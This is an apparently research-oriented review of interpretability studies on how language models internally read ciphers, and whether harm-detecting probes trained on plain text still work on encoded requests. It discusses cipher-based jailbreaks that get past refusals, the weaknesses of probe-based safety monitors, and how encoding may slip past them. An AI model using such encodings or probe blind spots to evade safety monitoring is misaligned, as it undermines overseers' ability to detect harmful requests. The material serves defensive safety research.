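Gross and colleagues report only briefly on the opposite direction, from cipher to English. All three models produced the English word whole rather than letter by letter. That would be good evidence of implicit reading if the word appeared well before the last layers, but they don't say in which layers it appeared. They also chose single-token words, so a model that answers correctly would normally produce the word whole anyway.

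### Ciphers and less common languages

Gross and colleagues then asked whether models represent ciphers in the same way as languages. They used steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. To make one for ROT13, they collected pairs such as "Nofbyhgryl! V'q or qryvtugrq" and "Absolutely! I'd be delighted", and computed the difference between the activations for the two versions. In outline, steering replaces the activation *h* at layer *l* with

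*h*<sub>*l*</sub> + α *v*<sub>*l*</sub>

where *v* is the steering vector and α its strength. The researchers steered layers 7 to 14 at strengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and GPT-4o identified the language or cipher of each answer.

Steering towards ROT13 made Llama 3.1 8B write in unrequested languages. At a strength of 0.8, it repeatedly wrote in Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek. At 1.0, the languages included Lithuanian, Yiddish, Croatian and Khmer. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, also produced Welsh, Old English and German, but more often its output misstated the language it was written in.

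The researchers also averaged the embeddings of 45 prompts for each of 16 languages and ten encodings, and plotted the averages. The encodings were close together. Inupiaq, Amharic and Kalaallisut were closer to them, especially ROT13, than languages such as German, French, Spanish and Japanese were. Gross and colleagues conclude that Llama models may represent ciphers and less common languages with some shared structure.

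The shared structure could have little to do with meaning. Averaging 45 prompts removes most of what any one of them is about and leaves what they have in common, which is mainly the form of the text. Inupiaq and ROT13 could be close simply because both are rare in training data and break into unfamiliar tokens. The closeness of Japanese to German, French and Spanish fits this explanation, since Japanese is unrelated to them but similarly common on the web. To test for shared meaning, a researcher would have to check whether a sentence in ROT13 lies closer to its English version than to other English sentences.

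The steering results have a similar problem. Llama 3.1 8B had written no ROT13 words correctly in 30 attempts, so a vector based on its activations for ROT13 text may represent something vaguer, such as text that doesn't look like English. Adding that vector could push the model towards any other kind of text it can write, including Welsh. A vector made from random strings of letters would be a useful control. If it also produced Welsh and Swahili, the effect would not be specific to ROT13.

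When the researchers repeated the experiment with shifts of 7 and 21, Llama 3.2 3B often replied in ROT13 or a shift of three instead, which are two of the three most common shifts in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined. The vectors seem to have represented shifted text in general, and the model then defaulted to familiar shifts.

The effect didn't transfer well to other models. Steering had little effect on Qwen and Gemma at strengths below 20, and higher strengths produced mostly random output. The two Llama models also differed from each other, with the rarer languages appearing when the researchers weakened the ROT13 vector in one and strengthened it in the other. Gross and colleagues suggest that they may not have found the right layers or prompts for Qwen and Gemma, which is plausible. For now, though, the evidence for a link between ciphers and languages comes from two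 small models from the same developer.

### A model trained to reason in ROT13

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* reports much clearer plaintext in a model fine-tuned to reason in ROT13. The researchers converted the original model's English reasoning to ROT13 and trained the model on about 85,500 examples. The model still gave its final answers in English. They tested it on 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For a question about the first American woman in space, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly.

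For each ROT13 word in the reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the lens gave to the English translation. This probability peaked at about layer 58 of 80, roughly the same relative depth at which "water" appeared in Llama 3.1 8B before that model wrote the word in leetspeak. While the 80-layer model was writing in ROT13 about a question on the US president in 1905, a cleaned-up readout from layer 58 began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born".

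The readout from layer 40 is much noisier but contains some signs of meaning. Where the model was about to write the ROT13 for "so", the lens sometimes showed a Chinese word for "so" or "therefore". These Chinese words are unrelated to the spelling of "so", which suggests that the lens was detecting the word's meaning before the model had determined its form. These are isolated examples from one transcript, and the researchers didn't count how often they occurred.

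The researchers then tried to reconstruct the whole reasoning without using the ROT13 rule. They took the lens's top token at each step, dropped repeats, and had a small language model rewrite the result as readable English. A larger model scored how similar this rewrite was to the true reasoning, from 0 to 10. Layer 58 did much better than layer 40, averaging layers 54 to 62 added little, and dropping low-confidence tokens helped considerably. The small model could also fill gaps by guessing, especially because every question asks for a state capital. To roughly estimate how much similarity comes from the shared format, the researchers compared the scores with those for reasoning from two randomly chosen questions.

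The model was writing the cipher, so these results are weak evidence about how a model reads one. The training method also made an English intermediate stage likely. The model had already learned to reason in English, and light fine-tuning on ROT13 versions of its own reasoning could have added little more than an encoding step at the end. The researchers acknowledge that this fine-tuning may have preserved much of the original model's activation space. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might not have an English intermediate stage.

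An appendix to the same study comes closer to testing for shared concepts. The researchers ran the model on the plain English name "Sally Ride", took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the activations for random words. This left a vector for the concept of Sally Ride at each layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between that vector and the activations during the ROT13 reasoning:

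cos( *h*<sub>*l*</sub> , *p*<sub>*l*</sub> ) = ( *h*<sub>*l*</sub> · *p*<sub>*l*</sub> ) / ( |*h*<sub>*l*</sub>| |*p*<sub>*l*</sub>| )

Here *p* is the concept vector. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The similarity rose around the encoded mentions of the concept and fell on either side. The difference from a random control was largest at about layer 20 and then declined slowly. The vector came entirely from plain English, so this is a case of detector transfer, which researchers also look for with probes for harmful intent. The whole transcript concerned Sally Ride's birthplace, so if the vector had responded only to the general topic, the similarity would have stayed roughly level.

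This peak and the one for the English words are nearly 40 layers apart. The concept may become active early and turn into a particular word only when the model is preparing its output, or the logit lens may work badly at layer 20. In either case, the model was partway through writing about Sally Ride, a subject it had chosen. Finding the same similarity with ROT13 text written by someone else would be much better evidence that the model recovers concepts when it reads.

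### Reading words that stand for other words

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested models on a cipher the models could not have seen before. The researchers replaced tokens in ordinary text with unrelated ones, so that "school" might become "apple". The prompt contained examples with their correct answers but no key to the cipher. In the reversible version, each token always had the same substitute. In the irreversible version, the substitute changed randomly each time, so the model had no consistent mapping to learn. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the model gains from consistent substitution.

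The researchers did not fine-tune the models. They replaced tokens with others of similar frequency and left punctuation and special tokens alone. The table gives accuracy with 20 examples, first for the irreversible version and then for the reversible one. The percentage after each task is the share of the vocabulary they replaced.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
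| Sentiment of film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Consistent substitution helped in most cases, though usually by only a few points. More examples tended to help on the reviews. With 50 examples, Llama's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 72.5% in the irreversible version and 82.6% in the reversible one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more accurate overall but didn't gain more from consistency.

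The models may have improved without recovering the original words. Suppose the cipher always replaces "love" with "today". A model that sees "today" repeatedly in positive reviews can learn that the word indicates a positive review, and can then classify the next review correctly without connecting "today" with "love". The model would have learned from the prompt, but it would have learned a new association for "today" rather than decoded it.

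Fang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for decoding more directly. They chose 30 common words, gave each a fixed substitute, and applied the lens one position before each substituted word, where the model is predicting what comes next. They then computed

rank difference = rank(original) − rank(substitute)

A lower rank number means a more likely word. If "school" ranks 900th and its substitute "apple" ranks 200th, the difference is +700, so the substitute is more likely. In the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the difference went from negative to positive with more examples of the reversible cipher, but showed no such trend with the irreversible cipher.

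Although the task is to read, the lens here measures what the model predicts. The result shows that the model comes to expect "apple" where ordinary English would have "school". Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model starts to understand the cipher, but the result doesn't show that reading "apple" activates the concept of school.

Repetition could also explain much of the change. In the reversible version, the same 30 substitutes keep appearing and the original words don't, so a model that merely predicts that recent words will recur would also come to favour the substitutes. Comparing "apple" with the other 29 substitutes would help separate the two explanations. If the model favoured "apple" only where "school" belonged, it would have learned something about that pair. The researchers also tried Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt so that the model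 will describe its content, but only the logit lens gave them usable results.

In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) encoded a few words in each multiple-choice question and included the full codebook in the prompt. For the lens experiments, they used Morse and two emoji-based codes. The models were Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without further fine-tuning. As with the token substitutions, the models had to read the cipher, but here they could look up each letter.

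Even with the codebook, the models scored much lower when a few words were encoded. Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.722 on the plain questions, 0.305 with three encoded words and 0.266 with five. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.663 to 0.301 with five encoded words, while Qwen2.5 7B still scored 0.512.

Shi and colleagues made one list of tokens from the answer options and another from the decoded words. At the last token of the input, they added up the probabilities that the lens gave to each list:

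*p*<sub>*l*</sub>(*T*) = Σ<sub>*v* in *T*</sub> softmax( *W* *h*<sub>*l*</sub> )[*v*]

The lists also included the beginnings of words, such as "wa" for "water", because the model might produce a word in pieces. The decoded words reached their highest probability in earlier layers than the answers did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models first translate the encoded words and then answer the question.

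Of the four studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model decodes words as it reads them. The lens is applied after the encoded words, and the words it finds are absent from the plain parts of the prompt unless the question repeats them. However, the rest of the question is in English, which can make an encoded word easy to guess, as when only "water" is encoded in "At what temperature does water freeze?" An unlikely word would be a better test, like the "owl" that GPT-4 changed to "own" when it decoded the sentence about a bridge. If the lens found "owl" where "own" would fit better, the model must have got it from the code. The model may also have been preparing to write out the decoded words before answering, in which case the lens would have picked up the start of explicit decoding.

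The same researchers counted the neurons that responded strongly to the Morse codebook and to the Morse words in the question. Both counts rose in the first layers. The count for the Morse words then fell steadily, while the count for the codebook rose further before falling. The rise for the codebook came before the lens began to find decoded words. This is consistent with the model consulting the codebook to decode the words, but a neuron's response to a Morse symbol doesn't show what the model has understood from it.

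They then asked a language model to explain the role of each layer from its top 30 lens tokens. The model linked the token "DataExchange", which appeared in layers 17 to 20, with updating data and possibly with decoding. This interpretation is hard to trust because "DataExchange" also appears in a layer-60 readout from *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, between "indeed" and "born" in a passage about Theodore Roosevelt, where it looks like noise.

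In a separate comparison, models that were good at answering the questions generally did better when Shi and colleagues had them decode and answer in different turns. So even a model that can do both steps has trouble combining them. The strongest reasoning models' scores fell much less when words were encoded. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.35% with no encoded words and 90.53% with ten. But o1 reasons in writing before it answers, so it may have decoded the words explicitly.

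### What the logit lens can miss

A decoded concept could be present in a model without showing up in the logit lens, particularly in the earlier layers. The lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one, and this assumption gets worse the further back a researcher looks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. Its creators estimate how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer, which goes into the logit lens formula:

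softmax( *W* · norm( *J*<sub>*l*</sub> *h*<sub>*l*</sub> ) )

If *J* leaves its input unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens. The two give very similar results in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also produces meaningful words at some earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, both produce mostly noise.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, and the Jacobian lens picked out the protein's biological function at intermediate layers. The function isn't visible in the letters of the sequence, just as "water" isn't visible in its ROT13 form, `jngre`. But unlike ROT13 text, the sequence has no underlying English text for the model to decode, so the model must have recognised the protein or its general type.

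A word that the lens shows at a token may have nothing to do with that token. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In an experiment with ciphers, the lens might show "water" at `jngre` because the model has decoded it, or because the rest of the conversation is about water.

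The study also makes the comparison with the Sally Ride vector harder to interpret. Its researchers made concept vectors in a similar way and split each into a part that the Jacobian lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when the researchers swapped one concept for another using that part alone, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. If the ROT13 model works in a similar way, encoded text could match most of the Sally Ride vector without matching the part that allows the model to name her, and cosine similarity wouldn't show whether that part matched.

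### Features for form and features for content

Lenses show words, whereas features can represent more general properties, such as the format of the text. The earliest relevant example comes from Bricken and colleagues, who studied 4,096 features in a one-layer model and found three that responded to base64. The main one responded to base64 strings in general and made further base64-like tokens more likely. A second training run produced a very similar feature (correlation 0.85), so it probably wasn't an accident of one run. A separate feature responded to hexadecimal text, which also looks like random characters.

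The second base64 feature responded to single digits and made digits less likely as the next token. This is because the tokenizer normally merges "78" into one token, so when "7" appears as its own token in a base64 string, the next token is unlikely to be "8".

The third feature responded strongly to `ICAg`, which is base64 for three spaces. Brian Chen, a member of the team, decoded the strings that activated it and found that they all contained readable text, usually computer code. The feature therefore distinguished base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data. This distinction depends on the encoded content only in a very general way, and a one-layer model could make it by detecting common groups such as `ICAg`, without representing what any particular string was about.

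A model can also have features for base64 as a topic. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B with the label "base64 encoding", which a language model wrote. The feature makes the words "encoder", "encoded" and "encode" more likely, as well as "Sixty" and "6". This suggests that it has more to do with the name "base64" than with strings such as `d2F0ZXI=`, but this is a guess, because the entry gives no examples of text that activates the feature.

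The best evidence that one concept feature can respond to very different kinds of text comes from pictures written as text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined faces drawn with keyboard characters (ASCII art) and faces drawn in SVG, a code that describes an image as a set of shapes. The researchers removed any comments that might identify the parts. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a single feature responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

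These features depended on context. An @ sign on its own didn't activate the eyes feature, but it did after a few characters had formed the top of a head. In the SVG faces, a circle counted as an eye only if it came after the circle for the face. When the researchers moved the curves that formed a dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar instead, so it evidently wasn't just matching a fixed string of characters to the word "mouth".

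The researchers found a "smile" feature using ordinary sentences about smiling, then suppressed it while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was drawing a face in SVG. The smile became a frown, and suppressing the feature at half strength made the mouth straight. Suppressing it also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a feature that only responds to both kinds of text, because changing the feature changed the picture as expected.

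Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the researchers hadn't yet investigated how the model gets from the characters to the concept. That step is the difficult part for ciphers. The parts of a drawn eye are arranged like those of a real one, and the model can use the rest of the face to interpret the drawing. `rlrf`, the ROT13 for "eyes", doesn't resemble eyes, so the model has to apply the substitution or remember the encoded word before a feature for eyes could help.

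None of the four cipher studies compared concept features between plain and encoded sentences, nor did the work on the base64 features or the eyes feature. The nearest result is the Sally Ride vector, which matched encoded text in a model trained to write it. Researchers could make the comparison fairly easily in a model that reads ROT13 well, by checking whether the eyes feature responds to both "The dog has brown eyes" and "Gur qbt unf oebja rlrf". They would also need a control such as "Gur qbt unf oebja rnef", which ends in "ears". If the feature responded at `rlrf` but not at `rnef`, the model would have recovered something about the word's meaning as well as recognising the cipher.

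## Whether harm detectors trained on plain text recognise encoded text

Harm detectors provide a coarser test than comparing concept features. Researchers train a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations for plain text, then apply it, without retraining, to the activations for encoded text. If the probe still separates harmful from harmless requests, the encoded text probably produces some of the same internal signal as the plain text.

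### How a frozen probe scores encoded text

A frozen probe keeps the weights *w* and the constant *b* that it learned from plain text, and scores every activation *h* as *w* · *h* + *b*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a probe for mentions of liquids has the weights (2, −1) and the constant −1. An activation of (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, and so does an activation of (5, 5). Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving an activation at right angles to the weights leaves its score unchanged. A sentence and its ROT13 version could therefore have very different activations and still get the same score.

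The invented scores below show how the test might turn out for six sentences. The probe raises an alarm for any score above 0.

| Sentence | Liquid? | Plain English | ROT13, not decoded | ROT13, decoded but shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water is cold | Yes | 4 | −2.0 | −1 |
| She poured the milk | Yes | 3 | −2.3 | −2 |
| He spilled some ink | Yes | 1 | −1.9 | −4 |
| The beach is sandy | No | 2 | −2.1 | −3 |
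| She closed the door | No | −1 | −1.8 | −6 |
| He found a coin | No | −3 | −2.2 | −8 |

Pairing each of the three sentences with a liquid with each of the three without gives nine pairs. In plain English, the sentence with the liquid scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. If the model can't decode ROT13, the order is close to random, and in this example the AUROC is 4/9, or 44%. In the last column, every score is 5 lower than in plain English. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 89%, but the probe no longer raises any alarms.

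### Before and after a model learned five ciphers

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest version of this test in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, using probes they built to detect conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Their main probe computes a linear score at every token from the activations of all layers. It averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores, so that one alarming word is less likely to decide the result.

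The cipher experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and five ciphers that are rare in pretraining text. It tested the probe, without retraining it, on encoded text with the original model and again after the model had learned the cipher. The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The ranges cover the main probe and three others, which combine the token scores in different ways.

| Cipher | How it changes the text | Main probe, before | Main probe, after | All four probes, before | All four probes, after |
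|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Character codes: "water" becomes `119_97_116_101_114` | 61.26 | 97.97 | 61.22–63.18 | 96.48–98.03 |
| Fibonacci | Reorders the letters: `etawr` | 61.95 | 98.78 | 59.27–64.42 | 98.21–98.88 |
| Polybius | Replaces letters with grid coordinates | 61.49 | 97.07 | 57.29–61.67 | 96.48–97.07 |
| Adjacent swap | Swaps neighbouring letters: `awetr` | 64.17 | 98.94 | 60.98–67.17 | 98.72–98.94 |
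| Walnut50 | Replaces letters using a shuffled alphabet | 61.50 | 98.72 | 57.00–61.67 | 97.77–98.81 |

On plain text, the main probe scored 99.90%, meaning it put about 1 in 1,000 harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order. For the ciphers the model had learned, it put 11 to 29 in 1,000 in the wrong order. The figure of over 98.85% for the ciphers in the paper's abstract describes only the best results. The main probe exceeded it on just one cipher, adjacent swapping.

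The earlier scores are all above 50%, but He and colleagues describe them as near chance and conclude that the original model couldn't interpret the ciphers. Adjacent swapping leaves words partly legible, so the model may have recognised a few. Walnut50 replaces every letter, so partly legible words can't explain its result. However, it leaves punctuation and word lengths unchanged, and these may also differ between harmful and harmless conversations.

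The large rise in AUROC after the model learned the ciphers is strong evidence of detector transfer. The probe didn't change, so it can't have learned to read the ciphers itself. A general rise or fall in its scores wouldn't explain the result, because that wouldn't change the AUROC. The model must have started to represent a difference between harmful and harmless encoded conversations that the probe was already sensitive to from its earlier training.

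Learning a cipher could have changed the model in other ways, but probes can keep working after a model changes considerably. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on eight later models developed from these. Although the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the later models, the probes' AUROC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points on the main test set. For the cipher experiment, He and colleagues report results only for models reading the cipher they had learned. A useful control would be to give Polybius text to the model that had learned Walnut50. If the AUROC stayed near 61%, the improvement would depend on knowing the right cipher.

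For the biological domain, He and colleagues trained the probe on a dataset of attacks that included disguised output, so its training text probably included some harmful text in an unusual form. This training clearly wasn't enough for the probe to detect harm in the five ciphers, or its earlier scores would have been higher, but it might have helped once the model could decode them.

The AUROC also doesn't show how many harmful conversations the probe would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Elsewhere, He and colleagues use a stricter version that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. On plain-text biology conversations, their main probe had an ordinary AUROC of 98.21% but only 82.15% on the stricter measure. They give only the ordinary AUROC for the ciphers, so the loss in practice could be much larger than a score of 97% or 98% suggests.

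### Probes that had already seen ciphers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports similarly high scores with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The paper introduces CIFR, a benchmark that tests whether safeguards can detect harmful requests in ciphers that a model has learned. The researchers trained a linear probe on last-token activations from layer 32 of 80.

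The probe detected every harmful request in the four ciphers it was trained on. It also detected 96.8% of those in a new shuffled alphabet, 99.3% in a new cipher that hides words in verse, and 99.5% in a keyed Polybius cipher, which the researchers count as an unseen family. They conclude that the probe detects stable features of the model's computation rather than surface patterns.

The study's design doesn't strongly support the conclusion that probes recognise harm in encoded text. In the published training procedure, the harmful examples come from models that had learned ciphers, and the harmless examples come from models that hadn't. The benchmark also contains no harmless ciphertext, because the researchers did not define harmless use of the cipher models. A probe that detected only whether text was in cipher could therefore score 100% on every cipher test.

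The new ciphers also resemble those in the probe's training set, which included another verse cipher and an ASCII cipher that turns letters into numbers, as a Polybius cipher normally does. The training set also had two other shuffled alphabets, so it is surprising that the new shuffled alphabet had the lowest score.

The researchers also trained the probe on plain text alone, which tests transfer. This probe had only limited success with unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe was learning a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. But it could equally have learned that ciphertext was always harmful, and one family of ciphers might be enough to learn that.

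This poor result from plain-text training seems to conflict with the success of He and colleagues. The difference could come from their measures. CIFR counts correct decisions, so a general drop in scores, as in the last column of the invented example, would hurt its result but not an AUROC. The probes also differed. One read a single layer at the last token, while the other combined all layers over many tokens and so had more chances to find a signal. Publishing the AUROC of CIFR's plain-text probe would help separate these explanations.

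CIFR also reports that many different directions in the model's activations could identify the harmful examples. The researchers fitted a probe, removed the direction it had found, and fitted another to what remained. They repeated this 500 times. Each of the first 100 directions separated the examples almost perfectly, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th.

If harm really occupies that many directions, a probe that tracks only one of them could miss harm that an encoding has moved into another, as the researchers point out. But ciphertext and plain text differ in so many ways that one would expect many directions to separate them, whether or not the text was harmful. When the researchers steered the model strongly along these directions, its response to a harmful prompt changed in much the same way whether they steered forwards or backwards, which looks more like general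 disruption than control over a signal for harm.

### What counts as harm to a probe

Even a probe that transfers perfectly to encoded text may not be detecting harm. Harmful requests in test sets often use different words from harmless ones, so a probe can do well by detecting alarming words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as probes. In controlled experiments, they traced the probes' success to trigger words and to patterns typical of instructions.

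Tsatsos found more mixed results. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", probes scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher in AUROC than classifiers given only the text. On another set, the advantage ranged from 3 points for one model to 20 for another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

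A word-counting classifier would find almost nothing to count in an unfamiliar cipher, so ciphers are a good test of whether the model has decoded something. But decoding a few alarming words might be enough to trigger a probe. If a model decoded only "kill" from an encoded version of the Python question, a probe that relied on such words would transfer from plain text to cipher and wrongly flag the question in both.

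Recognising the topic of a conversation could also be enough for the probe to score well. He and colleagues had two biology test sets. One compared harmful conversations with ordinary chats, while the other contained both harmful and harmless conversations about biology. They don't say which they used for the cipher experiment. The plain-text score of 99.90% is higher than the main probe's average of 98.21% across the two sets, so they probably used the first, easier set. If so, the probe could have classified most conversations correctly even if the model recognised only which ones were about dangerous biology.

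The same researchers made a harder test from 448 harmless prompts that contain alarming biological terms, in settings such as crossword clues and requests to correct typos. All the probes did worse on it. One older probe flagged a novelist's request for names of fictional diseases. The main probe did not, but it and most of the others wrongly detected real harmful intent in questions about a video game in which the player spreads a plague.

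Closely matched pairs of requests are a better test of whether a probe detects harm itself. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired 70 harmful requests with 70 harmless ones. Harmful requests could score above their partners even though the two groups' scores overlapped. A model may therefore represent a real difference within each pair even if no single alarm threshold can separate the two groups. If probes have this difficulty with plain English, errors in decoding encoded text will probably make it worse.

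### The request or the reply

The probe may have detected harm in the model's reply instead of in the encoded request. He et al. designed their probes to monitor whole conversations while the model is writing. Conversations in their weapons datasets average about 3,000 tokens, and the request may be only a small part of that. In the cipher experiment, they encoded the user's text with each cipher but don't say what they did with the reply.

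Before the model learned the ciphers, the probe scored only about 61%. If the replies had been in plain English, it should have detected the harmful ones easily, whether or not the model could read the request, so the replies were probably in cipher too or not included. If they were in cipher, the good scores after the model learned the ciphers would still suggest implicit reading, since the probe would have had no plaintext to work from. But those scores wouldn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful before it began to answer.

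Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, avoid this problem by rewriting each harmful request as a harmless one, typically changing seven words, and giving both the same reply. They put both versions in the same setting and ended each with "I can't help with that," so the reply gave no clue about which request was harmful. In one of their datasets, about a fifth of the requests are encoded with ROT13, leetspeak, a Caesar shift of three or reversed word order.

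Wu and Wei's encoded pairs also include a harmless version in the same encoding, which CIFR lacks, so learning that encoded text is suspicious doesn't help a probe. But they wanted to predict a probe's accuracy from model size and the number of training examples, not to test transfer. They included encoded examples in the training data, so the results don't show whether a probe trained only on plain text would work on ROT13. Researchers could test this with the same pairs by removing the encoded examples from training and reporting the score for each encoding separately.

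### Ciphers the model picked up by itself

A model that is deliberately taught a cipher may represent it differently from an encoding it has only seen on the web, such as Morse or base64. Deliberate training gives the model many examples of the cipher in ordinary conversation. Web text is more likely to contain short examples and tables of letters. From these, the model could learn to convert text without learning to use the content while it is still encoded. Guo found this gap between converting and using encoded text even in models that had been taught ciphers.

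A model that has picked up a cipher by itself may also make more mistakes, and probes can be sensitive to small errors. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos can break a probe that separates malicious from benign requests with an AUROC of 99.8% on clean text. That probe used Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the five-cipher experiment. A base64 request could cause similar problems even if the model had decoded most of the words.

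The closest evidence for an untaught encoding comes from *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It reports that open models recognise a "toxic concept" in prompts designed to get past safeguards, and base64 was among the types studied. To find the concept, the researchers paired these prompts with randomly chosen harmless ones, subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's, and took the main direction of the differences. They then used the model's output layer to find which words this direction favoured.

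This is weaker evidence than a frozen probe would give, because Zhang and colleagues extracted the concept again from the prompts they were studying. Random pairing also doesn't ensure that each harmful base64 prompt has a harmless base64 partner, so the direction could partly represent the encoding. One of their models was Mistral 7B, which misread nearly all the base64 requests in Maddula's test. If the concept also appears when Mistral 7B processes base64 prompts, it can't depend on the model decoding the whole request.

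A frozen probe might therefore do much worse on an encoding the model picked up by itself than on the five ciphers the model was taught. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the detection signal inside Qwen3 8B is weaker for political prompts in cipher than for those in plain text.

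## Why recognised content may not lead to refusal

To refuse an encoded request for the right reason, a model has to represent what the request says, recognise it as harmful, and then refuse. It can fail at any of these steps. A model may recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so a probe can detect harmful intent in a request that the model goes on to answer. A model may also understand the question "How do I kill the lights in my room?", represent it as harmless, and refuse anyway because of the word "kill".

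### Safety training covers fewer kinds of text

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early and influential explanation, mismatched generalization, for why encoding can weaken refusals. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that safety training never covers. In their main example, a large model picks up base64 during pretraining and learns to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contains few or no examples of refusing base64 requests. They expected the same problem with ROT13, Morse and leetspeak.

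"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports that changing the form of a request could get past the refusals of both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. It concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself, and that making models larger would not be enough. A larger model learns to read more encodings, so more of them could fall outside its safety training unless developers extend that training to match.

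Wei and colleagues inferred this from how models behaved in 2023. They couldn't examine the models' activations or training data, so they couldn't tell whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it without refusing. The difference matters in practice because developers could detect the harm from a model's activations, and act on it, only if the model recognises it.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

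Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the model should reply. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last marker token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At both positions, the model can draw on the whole request.

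They averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

*s* = cos( *h* , *μ*<sub>harmful, refused</sub> ) − cos( *h* , *μ*<sub>harmless, answered</sub> )

The model's mistakes were the informative cases. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, the pattern reversed, and the score matched whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

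The researchers then tested whether these signals affect behaviour. They computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the message and a refusal direction from those at the last marker. Adding either one to harmless requests made Llama 3 8B refuse, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. To separate the two effects, they followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. Qwen2 7B began to answer "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but generally kept answering "No" with the refusal direction. This showed that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it more likely to decline.

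Zhao and colleagues did not test encoded prompts, but their result affects how to interpret the probes researchers have tried on ciphers. A probe that reads only the last token of the whole prompt may mostly detect that the model is about to refuse, so it could miss an encoded request that the model recognised as harmful but was going to answer.

*SafeDepth* (2026) found recognition without refusal in models that can skip some of their layers. By layer 16, a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the model refused. In one case, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In another, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In both cases, the probe had already strongly identified the prompt as harmful.

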